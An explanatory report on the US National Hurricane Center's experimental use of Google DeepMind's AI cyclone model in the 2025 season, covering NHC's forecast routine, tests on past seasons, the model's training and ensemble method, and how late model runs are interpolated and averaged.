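# How the US National Hurricane Center used Google DeepMind's cyclone model in the 2025 season

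## How the National Hurricane Center makes a forecast

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC), in Miami, forecasts tropical cyclones, rotating storms that form over warm ocean water and become hurricanes once their winds are strong enough. It belongs to the National Weather Service, part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). In 2025 its forecasters began using artificial intelligence (AI) weather models in their live work. One of these, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, forecast the paths of that year's storms more accurately than any other single model. Forecasters used it within a routine of fixed hours and established tools, which determined much of what they could do with it.

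The National Hurricane Center says its Hurricane Specialist Unit continuously monitors the North Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. The Pacific area runs from the American coast to 140°W, where a sister center in Honolulu takes over, according to Hurricanes: Science and Society's *Hurricane Forecast Regions and Centers*. The unit issues coastal watches and warnings for the United States and its Caribbean territories.

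Other countries rely on the same forecasts. The World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations' weather agency, has made NHC its specialized center for the region. Hurricane specialist Daniel Brown counted 28 nations on the regional committee, from Cabo Verde across the Caribbean to Mexico and Canada, in FOX Weather's *Many more countries than US count on National Hurricane Center’s watchful eye*. NHC names the storms, forecasts them and recommends where warnings should go, and each government decides whether to issue them. Jamaica, which Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025, is on the World Meteorological Organization's *Hurricane Committee* list, and NHC's director, Michael Brennan, chairs the committee.

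### What the center issues

Every six hours, NHC issues an official forecast of where each active storm's center will be and how strong its winds will be. Wind strength, or intensity, is the maximum surface wind averaged over one minute, in knots (one knot, or kt, is about 1.15 miles per hour). The forecasts are for 12, 24, 36, 48, 60, 72, 96 and 120 hours ahead, according to *Forecast Verification Report*, NHC's review of its 2025 forecasts (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). The forecaster also estimates the storm's size, measured as the greatest distance from the center at which winds of 34, 50 and 64 kt blow in each of four quadrants. NHC does the same for disturbances that could become cyclones and affect land within 72 hours.

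The center publishes these numbers in several texts. According to its *NHC Tropical Cyclone Text Product Descriptions*, the Public Advisory is for a general audience, and the Forecast/Advisory gives the figures in a fixed format that software can read. In a third text, the Tropical Cyclone Discussion, the forecaster explains the reasoning behind the forecast: the observations used to estimate the current wind, the conditions likely to affect the storm, what the models show, and often how confident the forecaster is. The discussions are the best evidence of how forecasters used the DeepMind model in 2025, because each was written before anyone knew what the storm would do.

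A tropical cyclone is called a tropical storm when its winds reach 34 kt and a hurricane when they reach 64 kt. Forecasters sort hurricanes into five categories using the National Hurricane Center's *Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale*, which is based only on wind speed, not on flooding or storm surge. Hurricanes of Category 3 or higher are considered major.

| Category | Maximum sustained wind (kt) | Miles per hour |
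|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64–82 | 74–95 |
| 2 | 83–95 | 96–110 |
| 3 (major) | 96–112 | 111–129 |
| 4 (major) | 113–136 | 130–156 |
| 5 (major) | 137 or more | 157 or more |

NHC defines rapid intensification as a rise of at least 30 kt in a storm's maximum wind within 24 hours. A hurricane with 70-kt winds that strengthens this fast becomes a major hurricane within a day, and people on the coast may have prepared for a much weaker storm.

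### One cycle, from 1200 to 1500 UTC

Forecast cycles begin at 0000, 0600, 1200 and 1800 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC); 1200 UTC is 8 a.m. in Miami during the summer. The center issues each advisory three hours after the cycle begins. *Introduction to the NHC Forecast Process*, by two of the center's specialists (Berg and Brown, 2013), gives a timetable for those three hours.

At 1200 the specialist on duty starts by working out where the storm's center is, how strong its winds are and how far out they reach. The evidence comes from satellites, ships, buoys, radar and, for some storms, aircraft that fly into the hurricane. Instruments sample only a tiny part of the circulation and will probably miss the strongest wind, so the forecaster usually has to estimate it. Berg and Brown say this estimate is accurate to within about 10%. One morning in August 2011, for example, an aircraft in Hurricane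 Irene measured 109 kt at flight level, while its surface instrument gave 87 kt. Two satellite estimates were 102 and 90 kt, and the forecaster settled on 95 kt.

Satellite estimates of the storm's position arrive at about 1245. At 1300 the specialist sends the storm's position, motion, strength and size to a supercomputer and starts the models. The first guidance (the center's word for any model output a forecaster consults) comes back ten minutes later, from the simple models only. The large physics-based models take hours, so the forecaster uses their previous run, shifted to match the storm's latest position and strength.

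The specialist now has about 50 minutes to turn the guidance into a forecast of track, wind and size. Forecasters normally change the previous official forecast in small steps, because a forecast that swings one way and then back damages the center's credibility, Berg and Brown warn. Their example is Hurricane Dennis in July 2005. The official track pointed at the western end of the Florida Panhandle when the models swung sharply west, toward New Orleans. The forecaster moved the track only as far as Alabama. Twelve hours later most of the models had swung back east, and the official forecast lay in the middle of them, very close to the path Dennis took. Small steps make the forecast less accurate when a sudden shift in the models turns out to be correct, and a forecaster can't know at the time whether it will.

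A draft is normally ready on an electronic worksheet by 1400. If the storm may affect the United States, NHC then holds a video call with local forecast offices and other national centers to agree on the message and on any watches and warnings. The National Weather Service's *Tropical Cyclone Coordination and Emergency Operations* (2025) sets the rules and bars the public and outside users from both the call and the worksheet so that everyone gets the forecast at the same time. Watches go out about 48 hours before the expected arrival of tropical-storm-force winds, and warnings about 36 hours before. NHC releases the advisory at 1500, and the next cycle begins at 1800.

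### The guidance

No single model is best at everything, and their differences come largely from how they are built. Physics-based models, which NHC calls dynamical, divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve the equations of motion step by step. Global models do this for the whole planet. As of June 2026, NHC's *NHC Track and Intensity Models* lists a grid spacing of about 13 km for the American Global Forecast System (GFS) and about 9 km for the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

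A 13-km grid is fine enough to forecast a hurricane's track, because a hurricane moves mostly with the winds around it, and those winds belong to weather systems hundreds or thousands of kilometers across. Berg and Brown compare the storm in the simplest track models to a cork in a stream. Intensity is harder to forecast because it also depends on what happens in the ring of thunderstorms around the eye. When the aircraft flew into Irene in 2011, the eye was 20 nautical miles (37 km) wide. A 13-km grid puts about three cells across an eye of that size, too few to represent the ring around it properly.

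Regional hurricane models put a much finer grid around the storm. The main American one, the Hurricane Analysis and Forecast System (HAFS), has an inner grid of about 2 km, which gives about eighteen cells across the same eye. A grid this fine takes a lot of computing power, and NHC decides storm by storm when the model should run. Regional models also have a weakness in forecasting track. Two older ones still on the list, HWRF and HMON, take their starting state and edge conditions from the GFS, so errors in the GFS's large-scale winds can carry over into them.

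Forecasters' rule of thumb, according to the slides *What the Models Do and What they Don't Do* by NHC's John Cangialosi, is that global models are good for track and the storm's surroundings but poor for intensity, while regional models are good for intensity but less good for track. The 2025 results mostly fit this rule. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the ECMWF global model was among the better models for Atlantic track at four and five days but had little or no skill at intensity, meaning it was hardly better than a simple baseline that uses no information about the current atmosphere.

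A good intensity forecast also depends on a good track forecast. Berg and Brown point out that a modest change in track can take a storm over warmer or cooler water, across land, or into stronger wind shear (a change in wind with height, which tends to weaken a storm).

Statistical models, which are based on how past storms behaved, need much less computing power. The most basic, CLIPER, projects a track from the storm's recent motion, its location and the date, and NHC uses it mainly as a baseline for judging other models. Two more useful ones, SHIPS and LGEM, forecast intensity by combining relationships found in past storms with conditions, such as wind shear, taken from a physics-based model. In 2013 Berg and Brown still called statistical models the best available for intensity, though poor at predicting rapid changes, and said that NHC rarely forecast such changes. According to PreventionWeb's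 *Which hurricane models should you trust in 2025?*, official forecasts of rapidly intensifying storms were too low by 26 kt on average in 2010–2014 and by 16 kt, still close to a full category, in 2020–2024.

Forecasters usually rely on consensus aids, which combine several models, rather than following just one. The simplest aids take a plain average, which is generally more accurate than the individual models because their errors differ and partly cancel. The aid that matters most in NHC's discussions of 2025, the HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA), weights its members by past performance and adjusts for their known biases. A consensus works badly when the models split into two groups. If half predict that a storm will move west and half predict northeast, the average is a track that none of them predicts. Berg and Brown show such a split for Tropical Storm Nadine in 2012. A forecaster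 may then drop the models that look wrong and average the rest, but Berg and Brown add that choosing which to drop is very difficult.

An ensemble is a set of forecasts, usually made by running one model many times with small changes to the starting conditions or to the model itself. Each run is called a member. If the members stay close together, the forecast is probably fairly reliable. If they spread out, they show the forecaster what else could happen. On NHC's list, the GFS-based ensemble has 31 members and the ECMWF ensemble has 50. Forecasters also use the average of all the members as a single forecast, and this was the main way they used the DeepMind model.

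The specialist combines all this with their own judgment to produce the official forecast. The National Hurricane Center tells users that this forecast has smaller errors, on average, than any individual model. In 2025, however, the DeepMind model had smaller average track errors than the official forecast at several lead times.

### How an AI weather model differs

AI and physics-based weather models both start from the current state of the atmosphere. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett explains that a traditional model then solves the equations of the atmosphere, which takes an enormous supercomputer for every forecast, while an AI model applies relationships it has learned from the past between variables such as pressure, wind and temperature. AI models learn these relationships beforehand, in most cases by training on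 a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of several decades of the world's weather that combines past observations with a physics-based model. These AI models therefore still rely on physics indirectly, through their training data.

Once an AI model is trained, making a forecast takes little time and computing power, and Hogsett expects ensembles with thousands of members before long. He also sees a benefit in having both kinds of model, because they work differently and make different kinds of error, which gives a forecaster a better idea of the range of outcomes. But he says forecasters often can't tell why an AI model produced a particular result. Cangialosi rates AI models good for track and intensity but not for analyzing the storm's surroundings, where a forecaster would normally look for an explanation.

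His rating for intensity is a little surprising. The AI models on NHC's 2026 list have a 28 km grid, coarser than the GFS grid, which would suggest that they forecast intensity poorly. However, the DeepMind model's training included a historical record of tropical cyclones as well as reanalysis.

### The 2025 season

Cangialosi and colleagues count 13 named storms and 5 hurricanes in the 2025 Atlantic season, slightly below the 30-year averages of 14 and 7. However, four of the five became major hurricanes, and three of those, Erin, Humberto and Melissa, reached Category 5. Only the 2005 season had more Category 5 hurricanes. None of the five hurricanes made landfall in the United States. NHC issued 240 official forecasts for the basin, compared with about 325 in a normal season, so a comparison of models for 2025 rests on a fairly small sample. Intensity was also hard to forecast because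 there were 23 episodes of rapid intensification, and such cases made up about 10% of all forecasts.

NHC issued 298 forecasts in the eastern North Pacific, about 8% below the long-term mean. The season had more tropical storms than usual and an average number of hurricanes. Tracks and intensities were somewhat easier to predict than normal at most lead times. Hurricane Erick was one of the exceptions. Before it hit southern Mexico in June, it strengthened much faster than NHC had forecast.

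Cangialosi and colleagues write that 2025 was the first season in which NHC brought AI-based models into real-time operations, although Hogsett and Santos note in *NOAA Updates on Science and Technology* that the center had used "simple" AI guidance for decades. Its current list includes, for instance, a neural network that combines the intensity forecasts of other models. The models introduced in 2025 forecast the weather itself, and they came from Google, NOAA and ECMWF. NHC treated the season as an experiment and began using these models to prepare official forecasts as its forecasters gained experience with them. Many were still under development, and some did not reliably reach forecasters in time.

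## The agreement with Google and the tests before the season

By 2024, researchers had good evidence that AI models could forecast where a hurricane would go but not how strong it would be. Much of that evidence came from Colorado State University's Cooperative Institute for Research in the Atmosphere (CIRA), which later also tested Google's cyclone model.

### Four AI models on the storms of 2023

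*Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) tested four AI weather models on the northern hemisphere's tropical cyclones from May to November 2023, using more than 1,200 forecasts. The models were Google's GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and two versions of NVIDIA's FourCastNet. All four are open source, so CIRA could run them itself, and none had been trained on data from 2023. Earlier tests had used varying methods, which made it hard to tell how the models would perform at NHC. DeMaria and colleagues, including former NHC branch chief James Franklin, therefore used the center's own verification software and rules.

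An AI model can run in about a minute, but only after a physics-based system has supplied its starting picture of the atmosphere, so its forecast comes too late for the current cycle. The researchers therefore used the previous run, shifted to fit the current storm, as NHC does with the GFS. In the waters that NHC and its sister center in Honolulu cover, all the AI models except the older FourCastNet then had track errors about as small as the official forecast's out to three days, and smaller ones at four and five days. GraphCast did best, with errors 15% smaller at four days and 28% smaller at five days than those of the ECMWF model, the best of the established models. Its true advantage may be smaller, because across the whole hemisphere, with unshifted forecasts, its errors were at most 13% below ECMWF's, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

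The intensity forecasts were bad. Without adjustment, nearly all were too low, and the average error reached about 40 kt after three days. A forecast that far off would show a 110-kt major hurricane as a 70-kt Category 1. Shifting the forecasts to match the storm's current wind removed part of the error, but they were still less accurate than a simple baseline that uses only climatology and the storm's recent behavior. The older FourCastNet also produced three forecasts with winds above 500 kt, which DeMaria and colleagues left out of the scores because even a cursory check would have caught them.

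They suggest two reasons for the weak storms. First, the reanalysis from which the models learned understates a cyclone's strongest winds. Second, the models are trained to minimize the average error across the whole map. A model that puts a strong storm slightly out of place is penalized twice, once where it put the storm and once where the storm actually was, so predicting a weaker, broader storm scores better.

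To see how much this mattered, the researchers built an idealized storm with a maximum wind of 53 kt at 40 km from its center. They moved it 15 km, about the track error of a six-hour AI forecast, and found the maximum wind and radius that minimized the squared difference from the original. They repeated this step 28 times to match a seven-day forecast. The storm weakened, and by day five its strongest winds were about twice as far from the center. The AI models' storms weakened even faster at the start, so the training method probably explains only part of the weakening.

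NHC relies on consensus aids, so a new model can be useful if it improves the average, even if it isn't the best model. DeMaria and colleagues added four AI models to a track consensus of six established models. Added individually, each AI model cut the error by up to 5% at the longer lead times, and all four together cut it by 11% at five days. NHC's own five-day track forecasts had improved by about 2% a year since 2001, so the 11% cut equaled more than five years of progress. Adding all four to the intensity consensus made it worse at every lead time.

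### A model built for cyclones

Google's own general-purpose models also forecast intensity poorly, and forecasters didn't fully trust them, according to Meares (2025) in *How we're using AI to help track and predict cyclones*, an article on Google's company blog. Google then built a model specifically for cyclones, with records of nearly 5,000 past storms in its training data. In Michigan Public's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025), Kate Musgrave, a research scientist at CIRA, credits these records with improving the intensity forecasts.

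Two DeepMind researchers, Ferran Alet and Tom Andersson, presented the model at NHC's headquarters in Miami in March 2025. A leading hurricane specialist in the audience had suggested in a paper some years earlier that track forecasting might have reached its limits. Andersson recalls him calling the model's performance "potentially revolutionary."

Google also gave a group of trusted testers early access. According to Meares, they had been seeing the forecasts for about two months when the model became public, which would put the start in April. On a separate visit, Google product manager Olivia Graham went through the display with an NHC forecaster, who told her that much of the job concerns storms that haven't formed yet. In response, Google added an "expert mode" that marks where the model's individual forecasts produce a new storm. Each circle on the map represents one forecast in 50,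 or a chance of about 2%.

Google built and trained the model. NHC mostly tested it and told Google what forecasters needed, according to both company and government accounts. Graham nonetheless calls this co-development, and NHC's Wallace Hogsett also says the center partnered with DeepMind to develop the model.

### The tests on past seasons

Google published its first results on June 12, 2025, shortly after the Atlantic season began. According to Google DeepMind's *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (2025), the company had run the model on storms from 2023 and 2024 in the North Atlantic and eastern North Pacific. It scored the forecasts against NHC's best tracks, the center's after-the-fact record of each storm's position and strength. Following NHC's rule, it compared models only on cases that all of them had forecast.

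The model's five-day forecasts were on average 140 km closer to the storm's true position than those of the European ensemble, which Google considered the leading physics-based ensemble. They were about as accurate as the European ensemble's forecasts at three and a half days. Google found that the model's average error in forecasting intensity was smaller than that of HAFS, the American regional model with the 2-km grid. The model's forecasts of storm size were about as good as those of the physics-based models.

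Testing a model on storms it was trained on is a poor measure of how well it will forecast new ones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team avoided this problem in what appears to be the same test. They chose the model's design using storms from 2022 and did not change it afterwards. For each test year, they retrained the model only on data through the end of the previous year, so the model that forecast the 2024 storms was trained on no data from 2024.

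They report an average five-day error of 230 km for the new model and 370 km for the European ensemble. They put the gain in warning time at just over 30 hours, a little less than the day and a half Google had announced in June. The new model's three-day intensity forecasts were 3.75 kt more accurate than those of HAFS, but this advantage was statistically significant only from half a day to three and a quarter days ahead.

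These were strong results against single models. But NHC forecasters mostly work from consensus aids, and the June announcement included no comparison with those or with the official forecast, so it couldn't show whether the model would improve on what the center already had.

In a second evaluation, Musgrave and her team at CIRA found that the model had "comparable or greater skill than the best operational models for track and intensity," according to Google DeepMind, which gave no figures from their work. Musgrave said the team looked forward to confirming the result with real-time forecasts in the 2025 season.

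CIRA was a separate institution from Google, but the two had worked closely together. Musgrave, DeMaria and Franklin became co-authors of the 2026 study, as did Hogsett and John Cangialosi of NHC. CIRA also had ties to NHC, and one CIRA scientist, Jonathan Martinez, is a co-author of NHC's verification report for 2025. The same small group of experts helped to improve the model and to judge it. This doesn't make their findings wrong, and they had good reason to want an accurate answer, since NHC would have to use the forecasts. But it makes the live season a more important test, because nobody could adjust a model to storms that hadn't happened yet.

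### Weather Lab and the research agreement

Google announced these results together with a public website, Weather Lab. The site showed live forecasts from the cyclone model and two of Google's general weather models next to those of ECMWF's physics-based models. Visitors could also download and check more than two years of past forecasts. In the 2026 study's *Peer Review File*, an anonymous referee reported evaluating the live forecasts for other research and finding that the cyclone model predicted intensity and rapid intensification better than existing models. The referee noted that live forecasting is much harder than the usual tests in machine learning.

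The website let anyone, including people in a hurricane's path, see Google's forecast without waiting for NHC. Google DeepMind therefore described Weather Lab as a research tool, warned that its models were still under development, and referred users to their national weather service for official warnings. NHC's forecasters were already looking at the live predictions by then.

NOAA announced the formal agreement nearly three weeks later, on July 2, according to MeriTalk's *NOAA Google team up to tackle hurricanes with AI*. It was a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which NOAA uses for research with private companies when the work benefits both sides and serves the agency's mission. Google had shown NHC a working version of the model in March, but some trade reports presented the agreement as the start of the model's development. CDO Magazine (2025), for example, wrote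 of a partnership "to develop" a new model.

NOAA named NHC's Technology and Science Branch and its Hurricane Specialist Unit, which writes the official forecasts, to work with scientists from Google DeepMind and Google Research. Google agreed to supply cyclone forecasts in near real time and to run Weather Lab. NOAA agreed to supply data and output from its own models, and to evaluate Google's new and updated models routinely. The two would share the results with the public and other scientists.

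NHC valued the agreement mainly for speed. Its director, Michael Brennan, said the agreement would let the center "quickly evaluate" new forecasting technology as it appeared. Google got regular feedback from the people it hoped would use the model. NOAA has a similar agreement with the company Silurian AI, in which a NOAA laboratory provides hurricane data and expertise that the company uses to improve its own model.

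The agreement gave NHC access to a model it didn't have to build, but NHC depended on Google to produce and deliver the forecasts. The announcement listed integration into NOAA's systems as one of the aims, but it committed the center only to evaluating the model and left forecasters free to disregard it.

### What "experimental" meant

In the National Weather Service interview, Hogsett says NHC used the model "experimentally" in 2025. The specialist on duty still wrote the official forecast and decided how much weight to give Google's output. Forecasters could view the output alongside other guidance. A picture published with the interview shows the DeepMind ensemble for Tropical Storm Gabrielle on the same map as one of NOAA's own AI ensembles, in an experimental version of the Weather Service's display software.

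Hogsett describes a gradual move from testing to use. NHC and its partners verified the AI tools before any forecaster relied on them for an operational decision, but he gives no date when the DeepMind model stopped being a test and became guidance. Even after the season, he spoke of 2024 and 2025 as years of learning and building trust, and said that NHC was now "ready to begin" adding the AI models to its toolbox. Testing and real use therefore seem to have overlapped, since forecasters were trying out the model while they wrote forecasts that people depended on.

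The forecasters had to base their trust in the model mostly on its record, because an AI model is "something like a black box" to a forecaster, as Franklin told Michigan Public. In June 2025 that record was almost entirely reruns of past seasons, plus a few months of live forecasts.

Forecasters also could not count on having the model from the first day of the season. Cangialosi and colleagues had to leave the first two Atlantic storms and the first five eastern North Pacific storms out of their comparison of models because the version of the DeepMind forecast that NHC scores wasn't yet available. Judging by the alphabetical order of storm names, those five included Hurricane Erick.

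## What the model produces and how it reaches the forecaster in time

The DeepMind model computes a 15-day forecast in about a minute on one of Google's AI chips, according to Alet and colleagues. But the forecast NHC's forecasters used was at least six hours old, because the model can't start until ECMWF has finished its description of the current weather. NHC therefore shifted the forecast to fit the latest observations, as it does with the GFS. It also averaged the model's 50 forecasts into one, which left out some information a forecaster would want.

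### From the current weather to a storm track

The model starts from two snapshots of the global atmosphere, six hours apart. Both are ECMWF analyses, which estimate the weather at one moment by combining recent observations with a physics-based forecast. Each snapshot gives the temperature, humidity, wind and height at 13 pressure levels, along with surface conditions such as sea-level pressure and sea temperature. The grid has just over a million points, a quarter of a degree apart (about 28 km at the equator), and one snapshot holds about 86 million numbers. In *Ask a Scientist* (Hunt, 2026), an interview on Google's blog, Ferran Alet says that physics-based models are very good at describing the past and the present, and that AI uses this information to predict the future better.

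The network transfers the data from the grid to a mesh of points spread evenly over the globe. The mesh has 40,962 points, according to *WeatherNext Cyclones*, a guide by kashif, an outside developer who adapted Google's released model to other software. In 24 successive layers, the network combines the information at each point with that of the points around it, then transfers the result back to the grid as a forecast for six hours later. The model uses this forecast as the newer of the two snapshots and repeats the process, taking 60 steps to make a 15-day forecast.

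At every step the model also produces a set of cyclone maps, which general-purpose weather models don't have. One map shows how likely a cyclone's center is to lie near each point. In the training data, each real storm appears on this map as a smooth bump that peaks at the center and has a radius of about 120 km. In the *Peer Review File*, Google's team explains that a bump of this size covers several grid cells but doesn't overlap another storm's bump, since no two storms in the historical record came within 240 km of each other.

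The other maps give the maximum wind, the central pressure, the distance from the center to the strongest winds, and how far winds of 34, 50 and 64 kt reach in each quadrant. The value at any point is the strength or size a storm would have if its center were there. During training, the team scored these maps only close to real storms, because there is no correct value elsewhere.

The model feeds only its weather predictions back into itself, not its cyclone maps. Its forecast of a storm's wind on day three therefore depends on the weather it has predicted up to then, not on the wind it predicted for day two. The team chose this design because live estimates of a storm have different errors from the historical records, so a network that had learned to rely on the records might do worse in live use. The drawback is that the network does not directly use a wind speed that an aircraft has just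 measured. NHC uses that measurement afterwards, when it shifts the forecast.

A separate program, the tracker, turns the maps into a storm track. It starts from the storm's observed position and follows the peak from one map to the next, reading off the strength and size at each step. It can also start a new track where the model predicts a storm that doesn't exist yet. Some NHC forecasters have asked Google to stop relying on their live judgment of whether a cyclone exists, so that they can use the model as independent evidence of whether one has formed.

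Google replaced the tracker on September 25, 2025. Alet and colleagues explain that the old one blurred values by averaging them around a storm's center, and that its tracks sometimes jumped. The new one takes the values at the exact center and removes the jumps. The neural network stayed the same, but the intensity forecasts became noticeably better and the size forecasts much better. Before the change, forecasters saw poorer intensity and size forecasts than the model could produce. The new tracker was in place when Hurricane Melissa formed in October.

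### What the network learned from

The model learned from far more data on global weather than on storms. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), an article published with the Nature study, puts the global weather data at nearly 20 terabytes. The nearly 5,000 storms come from IBTrACS, an international archive of best tracks. The team used the figures recorded by NHC and the US military's Joint Typhoon Warning Center because some other agencies average wind speed over ten minutes instead of one.

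Five thousand storms are too few to train a large network on how the atmosphere behaves. Alet and colleagues therefore trained the model first on weather alone, using ECMWF's reanalysis for 1979 to early 2018, and added the storm records later. In the last stage they switched from the reanalysis to the analyses that ECMWF had produced in real time since 2016, because the model would start from these in live use. They also had it forecast up to eight steps in a row, or two days, and scored every step, so that it learned to work from its own imperfect forecasts. The version that ran in 2025 was trained on data through the end of 2024, according to kashif.

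To find out how much the storm records helped, the team trained a second version of the model without them. When they used a conventional tracker to find storms in the ordinary weather maps, the version trained with storm records had slightly smaller track errors from about five to seven days ahead, and its intensity forecasts were about the same. Intensity forecasts improved clearly when they used the cyclone maps instead. The storm records therefore slightly improved the model's weather forecast, but they helped mainly by letting it predict a storm's strength directly.

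### Fifty forecasts from one starting point

Forecasters need to know how uncertain a forecast is, so the model has to produce different forecasts from the same analysis. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) developed the method on a version of the model without cyclone maps and describe it in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*.

The developers trained four networks separately, each from its own random starting values. The four have the same design and learned from the same data, but their forecasts differ slightly, reflecting uncertainty that the training data didn't resolve. At every six-hour step of each forecast, the program also draws 32 random numbers that slightly change the network's internal settings. These changes stand in for everything the snapshots leave out, such as individual thunderstorms.

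The same 32 random numbers apply to the whole globe. With so few numbers controlling millions of values, the network can't vary the forecast for each place independently, so a change in one area has to fit the weather around it. If every grid cell had its own random numbers, the maps could fill with small-scale noise.

For the live forecasts, Google ran each of the four networks 16 times and kept 50 of the 64 resulting forecasts. Two networks supplied 13 each and the other two supplied 12 each.

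All 50 forecasts start from the same analysis, with no allowance for errors in it. Physics-based ensembles usually vary the starting conditions as well, because nobody knows the current state of the atmosphere exactly. The DeepMind model can account for that uncertainty only indirectly, through the spread between forecasts that it learned to produce in training.

### How training scores the forecasts

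During training, the network makes two forecasts of the same quantity, x1 and x2, and the training program compares them with the true value, y. The network learns to make the following score as small as possible:

(|x1 − y| + |x2 − y|)/2 − |x1 − x2|/2

This is the fair continuous ranked probability score, or fair CRPS, for two forecasts. The first part is their average error. The second part subtracts half the difference between the two forecasts, so forecasts that disagree get a better score than identical ones with the same average error.

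If a storm's observed wind is 100 kt and the two forecasts are 80 and 90 kt, their errors are 20 and 10 kt, which average 15. The score is that average minus half the difference between the forecasts, or 15 − 5 = 10. Two identical forecasts of 85 kt would also have an average error of 15 kt, but they would score 15 because there is no difference to subtract.

With only two forecasts, the formula gives the error of the closer one if both are too low or both are too high, and zero if one is too low and the other too high. In this example, the score is the 10 kt by which the 90-kt forecast missed.

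Averaged over many cases, the score is lowest when the spread of the network's forecasts matches the real uncertainty. Scattering them more widely makes the average score worse, because the two forecasts are random draws and both will often land far off on the same side of the truth. For example, forecasts of 50 and 60 kt for the 100-kt storm would score 40.

Earlier AI models predicted storms that were too weak, partly because of the double penalty for putting a strong storm in the wrong place. A model that produces many forecasts can address this by predicting a strong storm in each one and varying its position.

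The formula requires at least two forecasts. Using more would make each score less noisy, but the team found that the computing time was better used on additional dates. Because storms cover so little of the globe, the network could have scored well even if it forecast cyclones poorly, so the team gave extra weight to the map of storm centers and to the forecasts of wind and pressure.

### Strong storms from a coarse grid

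Google DeepMind says the model's skill at forecasting intensity surprised scientists because they had thought this mainly required a very fine grid. One cell of the DeepMind model's grid covers about as much area as 200 cells of HAFS's inner grid. Hurricane Irene's 37-km eye would fill little more than one cell, and the grid can't show the ring of thunderstorms around it in any detail.

Part of the explanation is that the model has learned how the recorded strength of past storms relates to the weather around them. It predicts strength from that relationship, so it doesn't have to simulate the ring. NHC's statistical models SHIPS and LGEM do something similar with far fewer inputs.

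Other AI models also seem to contain more information about a storm's strength than their wind maps show. Alet and colleagues tested this with GenCast, an earlier Google weather model whose storms are too weak. The forecasts improved significantly when they estimated the maximum wind from the storm's central pressure instead of taking it from the wind map. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* reports that a fairly simple method substantially reduces the intensity error of ECMWF's own AI model, although it remains difficult to predict exactly when a storm will strengthen most.

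These results make it plausible that a coarse model can get the wind roughly right, but they don't explain how it can do better than HAFS, which simulates the core of the storm on a 2-km grid. Google DeepMind calls this an open research question. The company also says that a smaller version of the model, with a 111-km grid, performs very well. Alet and colleagues are more cautious about their own small version, which they offer as a demonstration that doesn't reflect the skill of the full model.

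A forecaster who knows that HAFS has placed a storm in the wrong wind shear can discount its intensity forecast. Without a similar explanation for the DeepMind model's forecasts, forecasters have a harder time telling in advance which storms the learned relationship won't fit.

### Why a one-minute model arrives late

NHC calls a model early if it is ready in time for the forecast cycle in which it starts, and late if it isn't. Cangialosi and colleagues give the GFS as an example of a late model, since its 1200 UTC run finishes at about 1600 UTC, an hour after NHC has released the advisory for that cycle.

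The DeepMind model is also late, despite its speed. ECMWF's 1200 analysis can include observations made as late as 1500, when the advisory goes out, so the forecaster working on the 1200 cycle has to use the run that started from the 0600 analysis.

NHC makes a late model usable through a procedure it calls interpolation. It smooths the latest available run and shifts it so that its forecast for the current time matches the storm's observed position and strength. The run may be up to 12 hours old, so NHC can use a run from 0000 for the 0600 and 1200 cycles, but not for the 1800 cycle. The name dates from when models gave output only every 12 hours, and NHC had to fill in the values between before it could shift a forecast by six hours.

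The table shows the simplest form of this, which applies the same shift to every later hour. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Time | Run from 0600 UTC | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1200 UTC today | 20.0°N, 70.0°W, 80 kt | 20.2°N, 70.3°W, 90 kt |
| 1200 UTC tomorrow | 22.0°N, 73.0°W, 95 kt | 22.2°N, 73.3°W, 105 kt |
| 1200 UTC in two days | 24.5°N, 75.0°W, 100 kt | 24.7°N, 75.3°W, 110 kt |

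At 1200 the forecaster finds the storm at 20.2°N, 70.3°W with winds of 90 kt. The older run had put it 0.2 degrees too far south and 0.3 degrees too far east, with winds 10 kt too low. The procedure corrects the rest of the forecast by the same amounts, which raises the next day's forecast from a Category 2 hurricane to a major hurricane.

The shift assumes that the model's current error will last. That is reasonable if the model's forecasts have been too weak throughout this storm. But if the storm has strengthened briefly and is about to weaken again, the original 95 kt may be closer to the truth. The shift also doesn't account for changes in the surrounding weather since 0600. If a ridge of high pressure to the north is stronger than the model predicted, the shifted track still follows the old curve.

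The DeepMind model had a timing advantage over the ECMWF ensemble. A run from 0600 has to arrive by about 1230 to be useful for the 1200 forecast. The ECMWF ensemble arrives too late, so forecasters typically use its run from 0000, which is 12 hours old. In tests on past seasons, Alet and colleagues assumed a delay of only six hours for both models to be fair to the ensemble, so their figures probably understate the DeepMind model's advantage in live use.

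### What GDMI leaves out

NHC's code for the DeepMind forecast is GDMI. It refers to the average of the model's 50 forecasts after interpolation, which the final I indicates. Cangialosi and colleagues scored this version against the official forecast and the other models.

GDMI has a built-in advantage over a model such as HAFS, which NHC uses as a single forecast, because averaging the ensemble members partly cancels their errors. Alet and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the comparison, since forecasters use ensemble averages this way and NHC scores them alongside single forecasts. HAFS also needs too much computing power to run as a large ensemble, so the speed that makes 50 forecasts practical is part of the AI model's advantage.

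The average can hide the outcome that matters most. Suppose 40 of the 50 members predict winds of 80 kt in three days and the other 10 predict 140 kt. The average is 92 kt, a Category 2 hurricane, which no member predicts. A forecaster who saw only the average would miss a one-in-five chance of a Category 5. The same can happen with tracks, as it does when the models in a consensus split into two groups.

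An ensemble average can also hide the chance that a storm will die out. In their evaluation, Alet and colleagues averaged only the members in which the storm still existed, and required it to exist in at least 30% of the ensemble, or 15 of 50 members. If 30 members predict that a storm will dissipate and 20 predict that it will survive at 60 kt, this average is 60 kt and doesn't show that most members predict dissipation.

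Forecasters can recover much of this information by counting members. If ten of 50 members reach Category 5, the model's estimated probability of that outcome is roughly 20%. During the season, forecasters could see the individual forecasts on Weather Lab and in experimental display software.

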